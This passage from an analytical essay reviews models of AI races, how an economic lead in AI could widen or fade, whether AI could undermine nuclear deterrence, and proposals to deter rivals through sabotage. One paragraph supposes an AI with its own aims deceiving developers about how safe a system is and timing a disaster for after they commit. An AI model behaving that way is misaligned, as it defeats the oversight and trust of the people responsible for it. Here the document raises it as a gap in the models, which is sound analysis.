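Most of these models fit an unchanged world better than a transformed one. Armstrong's, Roussel's and Tan's models all end when somebody wins, and the loser never gets another chance. In a transformed world, companies would compete over each new generation of AI, and each winner would keep only part of the gains, and only for a while.

The effect of a smaller prize carries over well. Developers become more careful whether we lower *e*, *W* or *π*, or raise the follower's share *S*. But a dangerous race can occur even when the prize isn't decisive. In Gan's main case, a company a year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the market, yet the three race through takeoff in 18 months. Christiano's series of smaller prizes should therefore make developers less desperate, but may not slow them down.

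Risk also accumulates over repeated races. If developers accept a 30% risk once for a large prize, but a 5% risk each time for smaller prizes, ten rounds of the smaller races carry a total risk of 40%. The smaller races compare better only if people use what they learn in one round to reduce the risk in the next.

Repetition also makes it possible to reward restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is close to a model of a transformed world, since its firms earn profits continuously and can punish a rival that breaks away. The threat to race forever deters firms from breaking away because there is always more profit to lose. If everyone expects a final round that gives the winner a DSA, the threat won't deter anyone in that round, and knowing this weakens it in earlier rounds. How much the years of practice would help therefore also depends on whether a decisive prize follows the smaller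 ones, which Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute.

But a transformed world probably has more developers, and both Gan and Armstrong et al. find that more developers usually mean more risk. *Racing to Ruin* extends its result about visible stops to more than two firms, but only if all of them see every stop immediately.

### What the models leave out

The players in these models stay the same throughout, but real companies merge, fail and lose staff to new competitors, and a government might take control of one during the race. States are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American administration also has to win an election every four years, which can lead it to favor policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

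AI appears only as a prize and a source of random disasters. In a transformed world, capable and honest AI could also raise *g*, the speed at which safety improves, and shorten the delay before a rival notices a breach. AI with aims of its own could make a system look safer than it is, leading firms to believe they were below the threshold when they were well above it. Such an AI could also wait until the firms had committed themselves before causing a disaster, so the timing of disasters might no longer be random.

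The models also include only the harm that a catastrophe does to the players. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, for example, treat the end of the world as a loss of future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about the wider harm. The models may therefore be too pessimistic about developers who mean what they say about safety, unless those developers also think that only they can be trusted to build AGI first.

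Perhaps the largest omission in these models is uncertainty about how much winning is worth. Nobody knows this about AGI, and beliefs about it affect the race whether or not they are true. In Roussel's main example with two equal states, suppose a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good. If both states think the winner takes everything, each will race even against a rival that pauses, but a mutual pause is stable if they think the winner's advantage is 0.7. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who thought in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, worried that a country could start one by acting as if it were already under way. Its rival would see it racing, conclude that the prize must be decisive or that restraint was hopeless, and race as well.

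## Economic models of a lead that grows or fades

The models of racing take the value of winning as given. Economists can estimate part of that value by modeling how two economies develop after one gets advanced AI first. If the gap between them tends to close, the winner's advantage lasts only a few years. But the leading country could eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) without attacking anyone if the gap tends to widen.

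Tom Davidson explored how this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He called the essay speculative and set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### Why the larger economy would pull away

In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks AGI combined with robots would end this pattern, because an economy could then use its output to build more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

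He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *kY*, so a country with 50% more output also grows 50% faster. If the leader starts at 150, the follower at 100 and *k* is 0.0002, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

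| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 375 | 167 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |
| 33 | 15,000 | 294 | 51 |

The equation gives infinite output a few months later, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits. Throughout that period the follower stays 16.7 years behind while the gap in output grows, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars on a ramp.

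Growth would have to become very fast for one country to produce nearly everything. Davidson calculates that a country with 50% more output is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If it stays 14 years ahead and output later doubles every two years, its lead is seven doublings, which makes its output 128 times as large. He thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, he found explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects an intelligence explosion but still disagrees with forecasts of explosive growth by orders of magnitude.

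The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a simple version of the sceptical argument. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. The article argues that AI will have little effect on much of the remaining work, such as care, construction and hospitality. This is a good objection to forecasts that assume AI will do only office work. Davidson assumes that machines can do the physical work too. If they can't, his argument fails, because the remaining human tasks would hold back everything else.

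### Trade, supply chains and the 50% condition

The equation treats each country in isolation. But countries that trade grow together, so the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, would outgrow the rest. If the United States kept its quarter of world output but stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it.

Davidson therefore adds the condition that a country or bloc must produce more than half of world output. It could then outgrow the rest without trading with them, and could refuse any deal that would make it lose its lead. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%. They could start at once, but would lose their majority if any one of them left.

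A lead in AI might take a single country past half of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The same rise would take China to about two thirds. The Business Times' *AI is not enough to arrest China's decline* puts the current shares at 26% for the United States and 16.5% for China, which would become 74% and 61% after an eightfold rise in each ratio.

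Britain is a weak precedent for passing 50%. Its eightfold rise took four centuries and started from almost nothing. Industrial output alone shows a faster rise, and also a fall. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, reproduces these estimates of shares of world industrial production:

| Year | Britain | Rest of western Europe | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 15.2% | 0.1% | 32.8% | 24.5% |
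| 1830 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 29.8% | 17.6% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 25.4% | 7.2% | 19.5% | 8.6% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 30.0% | 14.7% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Britain's share rose twelvefold in 130 years but stayed below a quarter, then fell by two fifths in the next 33 years. Other industrial countries caught up, while China and India lost most of their shares. Diffusion reached some countries much sooner than others, so not every country recovered when the leader lost its position.

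No country can make everything it needs. Davidson gives the example of semiconductors, which depend on specialised firms in many countries. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If the US produced more than half of world output before the break, it still would afterwards, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. A gradual separation would reduce output less, and the US might win a favourable trade deal just by threatening to separate.

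This reply is too optimistic in one respect. In Davidson's equation, a country that loses two thirds of its output also loses two thirds of its growth rate. The leader in the first table would need almost seven years to grow from 500 back to 1,500, compared with about four if it kept growing at 30% a year. The losses might also be unequal, because a country that can't buy chipmaking machines suffers more than the country that makes them.

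### Diffusion

Davidson finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. A leader has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did during decades of rapid growth. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 with a graph of performance against computing power, and Davidson thinks even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their AI on the output of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

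Companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by having its systems teach, say, German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The United States could lead in AI while most of the new machines were in other countries.

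An American firm profits from each such sale, but foreigners learn from it, and the firm has no reason to care about America's share of world output. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if its government made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop these sales. A small group might do this after seizing power with the help of obedient AI. The United States and its allies might also do it to shut out authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether either effort would work.

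Diffusion does more to help a follower catch up than to help it overtake the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through knowledge from the leader. This knowledge stops flowing if the follower gets ahead, so the follower needs good research of its own to overtake. The economist Jason Furman thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas, as Sweet reports in *Who'll win AI race?* (2026).

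Kokotajlo expected technology to spread less than Davidson did, because he still expected leaking, spying and copying to speed up much less than research. If AI makes a country's technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, and foreign engineers still need a year to copy a product, the product is a century out of date by the time they finish.

He also expects fewer leaks once AI does the research. No employee would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a team of AIs in a data centre, and the leader's AI would be better at stopping hackers. In his hoarded-ideas model, the leader would then keep more of its discoveries.

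Davidson replied that the rivals would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times as fast, he argued, it should speed up copying about as much, since a copier starts with more clues. But Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence and rivals whose AI was at least six months behind, which at that pace of progress could make them far slower at copying. Davidson agreed that such a leader might outgrow everyone else, but he expected progress in AI software to level off eventually, after which the rivals would soon have AI that was nearly as good.

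Much then depends on whether the leader has already built most of the world's useful factories and machines. Davidson doubted that robots could multiply so quickly. He also thought that firms with rare skills, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could wait six months and work with a rival instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find ways to buy, bypass or outwit them.

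Kokotajlo's argument fits an unchanged world better, because rivals there would have little AI to help them copy the leader. In a transformed world, many countries would have used capable AI for years, so they could copy faster, unless the leader's AI had improved so much that theirs was useless for copying it.

### Keeping the allies and the lead

Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

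Davidson replies that some people do take such risks, as coup plotters do, and that AI might let members make binding promises. He puts more weight on two other answers. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, since no faction within it would have a similar cause of its own. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop a faction from breaking away. The second answer is less convincing if a few people own the AI, because a government gets much of its power from taxing and employing a population that would no longer produce much.

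A lead gained through growth might also be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and others would catch up. Davidson thinks space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy that doesn't. Its share would increase only if the first country to arrive could claim a larger share of space than it had of the economy, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

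A single company would find this much harder. In Davidson's example, the company has a monopoly on advanced AI, $1 trillion of factories and machines, and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it. Davidson expected capital to double about once a year just after AGI, so he thought this unlikely. He later found it more plausible, because the nine months should start after AI software has improved much further.

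### RAND's model of three gaps

Davidson treats diffusion as an obstacle that a government could try to remove. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) treats diffusion as a rate at which leads fade and compares it with the forces that make them grow. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) is a regime in which those forces are stronger than diffusion, so an early lead widens and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. A DEA need not give the leader any power to coerce others.

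The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, *x*, is how much more productive the leader's technology is.
- The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap, *h*, is how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.

Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means twice as much and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, and while there is enough hardware, the gaps change each year by

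- technology: *λₓx* + *βz*
- deployment: *ρx* + *λ_z z*
- hardware: *μy* + *λₕh*, where *y* is the gap in income per person.

Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A value of −0.2 means that imitation and catch-up investment halve the gap about every three and a half years. The other terms connect the gaps. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (*β*), better technology leads to wider use (*ρ*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*μ*).

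If *λₓ* is positive, better AI makes AI progress faster and the technology gap grows by itself. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. But the gaps can also widen when both *λₓ* and *λ_z* are negative, provided that

*βρ* > *λₓλ_z*.

For the lead to grow, learning from use multiplied by the effect of better technology on use must exceed the product of the two decay rates. Suppose both decay rates are 0.2 and both gaps start at 0.2, which makes the leader's income 49% higher when investment adjusts quickly. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by about 10% a year, and after 20 years the leader is only 6% richer. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10% a year, and after 20 years the leader is 19 times as rich. Technology spreads equally fast in both cases.

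This "development flywheel" soon needs more hardware than the leader has. Deployment then can't outrun the hardware gap, which might seem to help the follower. But a richer country can also afford more data centres, and the gaps widen if

*βμ* > *λₓ*(*λₕ* + *μ*).

With decay rates of 0.2 and the strongest learning effect Sytsma considers (*β* = 1), this requires *μ* to be above 0.033, which in Sytsma's calibration means investing roughly 3% of output a year in AI infrastructure. The calibration ranges from 0.3%, close to global cloud spending in 2025, to 10%, a wartime effort. The hardware route to dominance therefore seems to need much more investment than was usual in 2025.

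The cotton industry shows that a lead can last after the technology has spread. Crafts notes that Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903, although by 1903 everyone knew the technology and Lancashire's wages were six times Japan's and nine times China's. Its advantage came from having suppliers, skilled workers and marketing expertise close together. Large-scale production had created these strengths, much as using AI widely gives Sytsma's leader experience.

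### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to higher productivity. The table shows how often the gap tended to close and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
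|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs the gap widens slowly, and after 20 years the leader is on average only 30% richer. A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, but it makes extreme gaps more common.

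Two countries that start with equal output reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years only if the leader's annual growth is about 26 percentage points higher throughout. If the leader then put 10% of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's annual output. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, found growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 only for economies in which AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

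About 96% of the extreme outcomes (1,942 of 2,024) include self-reinforcing AI progress. Another 80 come from reinvestment in hardware, and only two from the flywheel alone. Roughly six in seven draws without self-reinforcing progress would meet the flywheel condition on the ranges Sytsma chose, but hardware usually runs short before the gap becomes extreme.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range chosen for *λₓ*. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes progress self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs. All of those runs count as a widening gap, however weak the feedback, so the gap could close in at most three eighths of the runs. About 78% of the self-reinforcing runs end in a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the others. For someone who rules out self-reinforcing progress, the relevant figure is therefore 5% to 6%, not the headline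 range of 39% to 62%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research would make software progress several times faster, then assumed that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.25, and fewer than half the draws would be self-reinforcing. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for *β* and *ρ*, which range from 0 to 1. The simulations are useful for comparing the routes to dominance, but they are little help in estimating how likely dominance is.

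### When a follower tries to stop the leader

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene when the leader became five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, its learning from deployment and its investment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented the 100-fold gap.

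| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial mostly fails against an intelligence explosion because it does not remove the cause. Even the strong version lowers *λₓ* by only 0.06, while the self-reinforcing values go up to 0.50. A policy that could stop the leader's AI research would do better, so the 12% partly reflects the size of the policy Sytsma chose to test. The 93% comes from only about 80 runs.

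Starting denial earlier helps, and strong denial prevents about a quarter of the explosive cases if it begins while the gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. This doesn't fit well with the results without an explosion, where stronger denial at the same fivefold gap raises the success rate from 30% to 93%.

The model also leaves out how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such restrictions, and what they would cost that country. Countries usually restrict technology exports to stay ahead. A follower could hold back the leader in a similar way only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as chipmaking equipment or minerals.

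### What the model leaves out

With only two blocs, there are no alliances and no third countries that could sell to both sides. Davidson's German factories don't fit easily into either bloc. An American company that sold them AI would gain experience that improved its models, and Germany would gain the robots, so a single sale could widen the technology gap while narrowing the gap in physical production.

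The leader also never starts behind in any of the three areas. In reality, one country may have better AI while another is better at building and using it. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) describes a simulation in which the United States stays ahead of China as long as AI is a tool that helps people. Once AI works independently, the number of AI agents matters more, and China could catch up with or overtake the United States through scale.

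Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, that it does what its operators want and that nobody misuses it. Sytsma also leaves out war and military power. A leader that lost control of its AI would not enjoy 20 years of growth, and a frightened rival might attack long before the gap reached 100-fold. The rates also stay fixed however large the gap gets. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder or found more to copy as they fell behind, the gap could settle at a very large size instead of growing forever.

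Even so, the model weakens the common assumption that a transformed world can't produce a dominant country. AI could spread widely and improve gradually while one country used it more, earned more and built more data centres every year. In a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 14.5 years to reach a 100-fold gap this way, compared with about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some explosive runs take only three. Other countries would have more time to respond and more policies that might work. But they would have to watch how quickly the leader was deploying AI and how much of its income went into hardware, because their best models could keep up with the leader's even while their economies fell behind.

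## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country can be far richer than a rival and still fail to control it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, gave the example of North Korea in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in November 2025 and published in March 2026. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they can't make it give way on what it cares about most. Winter-Levy argued that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the result of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war.

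Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of any claim that AI will give one major power a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over another. A nuclear power relies for protection on its second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale says that to have a DSA, a state must be able to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

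An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, since one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and these chances were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 37%. At 99.9% per target, it would be 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. If one deception can hide many weapons, failures will tend to occur together. Complete success is then more likely than these figures suggest, but a failure would leave more weapons to retaliate with.

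Experts disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think that destroying 90% achieves little, because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Choosing between these views is a political judgement that better AI will not settle.

### Why deterrence would probably survive

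Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, consider three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the weapons first, stop the order to launch from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is huge and noisy, radar hardly works underwater, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the other side would try to deceive those sensors and would protect its submarines near its coast. During parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well, though never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

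AI has a better chance against missiles that Russia and China move around by road. The United States probably collects more data about them than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. But the defender can move and hide its launchers or build decoys, often quite cheaply, so even a country with weaker AI can leave the leader unsure where the real launchers are.

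Missile defence favours the attacker even more. AI might help distinguish warheads from decoys, but extra decoys usually cost less than extra interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The two are least sure about command networks, because AI is already changing cyberattacks and might help either attackers or defenders more. States protect these networks with deep bunkers and several independent systems. Some have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the crew to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch missiles if it determined that the country's leadership had been destroyed.

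Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, although they say a fast takeoff could change this. Nobody can rehearse a complete disarming strike. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to stake the country on an untested claim. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also mention American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but this is weaker support because the American advantage was smaller than it looked.

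Their best argument is that an attacker has to solve all these problems at the same time, which would take several breakthroughs. For example, getting much better at finding submarines would achieve little if the mobile missiles survived.

Even if deterrence holds, a country that leads in AI could win wars in third countries and gain much of the world's influence without a decisive strategic advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough. If China won the race to AGI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea.

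### Why a large gap might defeat it

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but that its cost has prevented it. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the rival can no longer save its deterrent by building more missiles.

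Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but this example requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would lower the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Even the tenfold reduction looks hard to achieve. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, production accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and the rest goes to research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, production costs would still have to fall by 68% to 80% to bring the total down to a tenth of its present level. But Pimpale expects production to become cheaper, with larger savings on military products, which need more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

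The example also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the leader's costs fall a hundredfold and the rival's fall tenfold, an interceptor and a missile both cost $100,000. So the result depends on the gap between the two countries' AI, as Pimpale's title suggests.

A much richer leader could manage with a worse ratio. In Sytsma's extreme case, where one bloc has 100 times the other's income, the richer bloc could spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends and still use only a tenth as large a share of its income. Over time, a decisive economic advantage (DEA) might pay for defences that defeat a rival's deterrent. But the leader would still need to be nearly certain that the defences would work, and a frightened rival would see them being built.

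In *AI and International Security* (OpenAI, 2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. Before the last of 12 planned American missile submarines went on its first patrol, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

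They offer this as an illustration, and say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. Faster research could also make submarines harder to find, but a submarine stays in service for decades, so a navy can't replace its fleet as quickly as scientists improve sensors. Winter-Levy cites one specialist's view that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. At ten times the usual pace, 20 years of progress in sensing would take two, so any prediction of how long a deterrent will last depends on how fast research will go.

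### A sudden lead and a gradual one

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress produces a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, those states are vulnerable until they adapt. This is most likely in an unchanged world, where governments have had little reason to prepare.

Rivals might not know that the period had begun. A country that suddenly becomes much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects gives few outward signs of it, whereas rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have time to respond.

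A sudden lead also gives the leading country little time to prepare. After six months of very fast progress in AI software, it would have built few of the weapons and sensors in Pimpale's scenario. Its armed forces would still need to test new methods, change their plans and persuade a president. The country might therefore have only a brief opportunity and no safe way to use it. This opportunity would be most dangerous if the country could act mainly through software, or if its AI had taken over decisions that people would normally make slowly.

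Gradual progress gives everyone time to build countermeasures, but these can start an arms race. States that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike will build more warheads and disperse their launchers, and might let more commanders order a launch. Goldstein and Salib also mention automatic launch systems and even threats to detonate a hidden stockpile large enough to damage the world's climate. Such measures make deterrence harder to defeat but accidents more likely. If they raised the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war from 0.1% to 1%, the chance over ten years would rise from 1% to almost 10%.

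Any such race would start with few legal limits. Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States, Russia and China are all modernising their arsenals and adding AI to their nuclear command systems. Kimball describes a growing consensus that a human must authorise any launch, but governments have not agreed on what this requires or how to check it.

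### War over an advantage that may never come

A state could start a war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI, even if AI would never have provided one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the incentive to attack depends on what the state believes, and that it is stronger if the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate others.

Pruet and colleagues compare two cases for a country that is permanently behind. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than war. A country that believes it still has time to respond is therefore less likely to attack, even if it is wrong.

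In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, since a state that has just built AGI may have its greatest military advantage before others catch up. Most discussion of preventive war focuses on the country that is behind, so it may overlook the greater danger from the country that is ahead.

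Belief in a decisive lead could do harm well before a war. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to allow less time for nuclear decisions and to target one another's AI and chip industries. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's crisis exercises favoured a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

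### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this incentive to attack into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the AI data company Scale AI.

They argue that no major power would wait while a rival came close to superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other powers would sabotage the project first. They could start by covertly interfering in the AI's training and, if this failed, physically attack data centres. If every power expects this response, a sudden bid for dominance looks like a bad idea.

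Hendrycks and colleagues think states would be inclined to behave this way anyway, and want to make it less dangerous. Under their proposal, states would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and agree on a series of increasingly severe responses. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop ways to verify what rivals use their computing power for.

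MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government instead threatens to act before a rival has used its AI against anyone, so it has to know when the rival's project has become dangerous. Much of the criticism concerns how difficult this is to know.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that there is no clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully automated AI research would be such a line. They add that a vague deterrent can still work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

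Automated AI research is a better threshold than "AGI", but it is still hard to define, because a company could leave a few people nominally in charge of work that AI does almost alone. Governments may have little time to agree on a definition, since Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. One critic objected that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case a response after the threshold was crossed would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years.

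Even a clear line is useful only if rivals can see when someone crosses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. A government might see China buying many advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new algorithm and do nothing. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but better algorithms are not. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power. Spying on a rival's progress can also turn into stealing its methods, which makes the rival more secretive.

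Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They propose inspections and other forms of transparency as a remedy. This is a fair defence of inspections but a weaker defence of the threat of sabotage, because a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its project, as Arnold also argues.

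Dispersing its computing makes a project harder to stop as well as harder to see. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training across many sites, move it after an attack or put data centres underground. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons.

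Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and that disruption at a few weak points in the chip supply chain could stop it for months or years. A reader who defended the proposal on Wildeford's site added that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated, and suggested that stealing a rival's AI would count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft seems much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

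In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to a commentary on Georgia Tech's website, this was the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The attack weakens the objection that governments would treat data centres as off limits, and shows that large ones are hard to protect. But Iran was already at war, and it was not trying to stop an AI project in a nuclear-armed country.

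An attack on American or Chinese data centres would carry a much greater risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some chance of American domination to nuclear retaliation. The threat of sabotage may also fail because a country that gives up its AI project loses what sabotage would have destroyed, so it might as well continue and hope to finish in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the project slower and more expensive, and its developers more careful about the riskiest methods. The threat could therefore be useful without stopping anyone, but only if the sabotage didn't lead to war.

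Mazarr would replace the threat with promises not to attack, better intelligence and defences that let a country survive a surprise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. This contradicts MAIM, under which states would leave their AI projects vulnerable. Hardened data centres make an unnecessary attack less tempting but also make a reckless project harder to stop.

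### When the threat is credible

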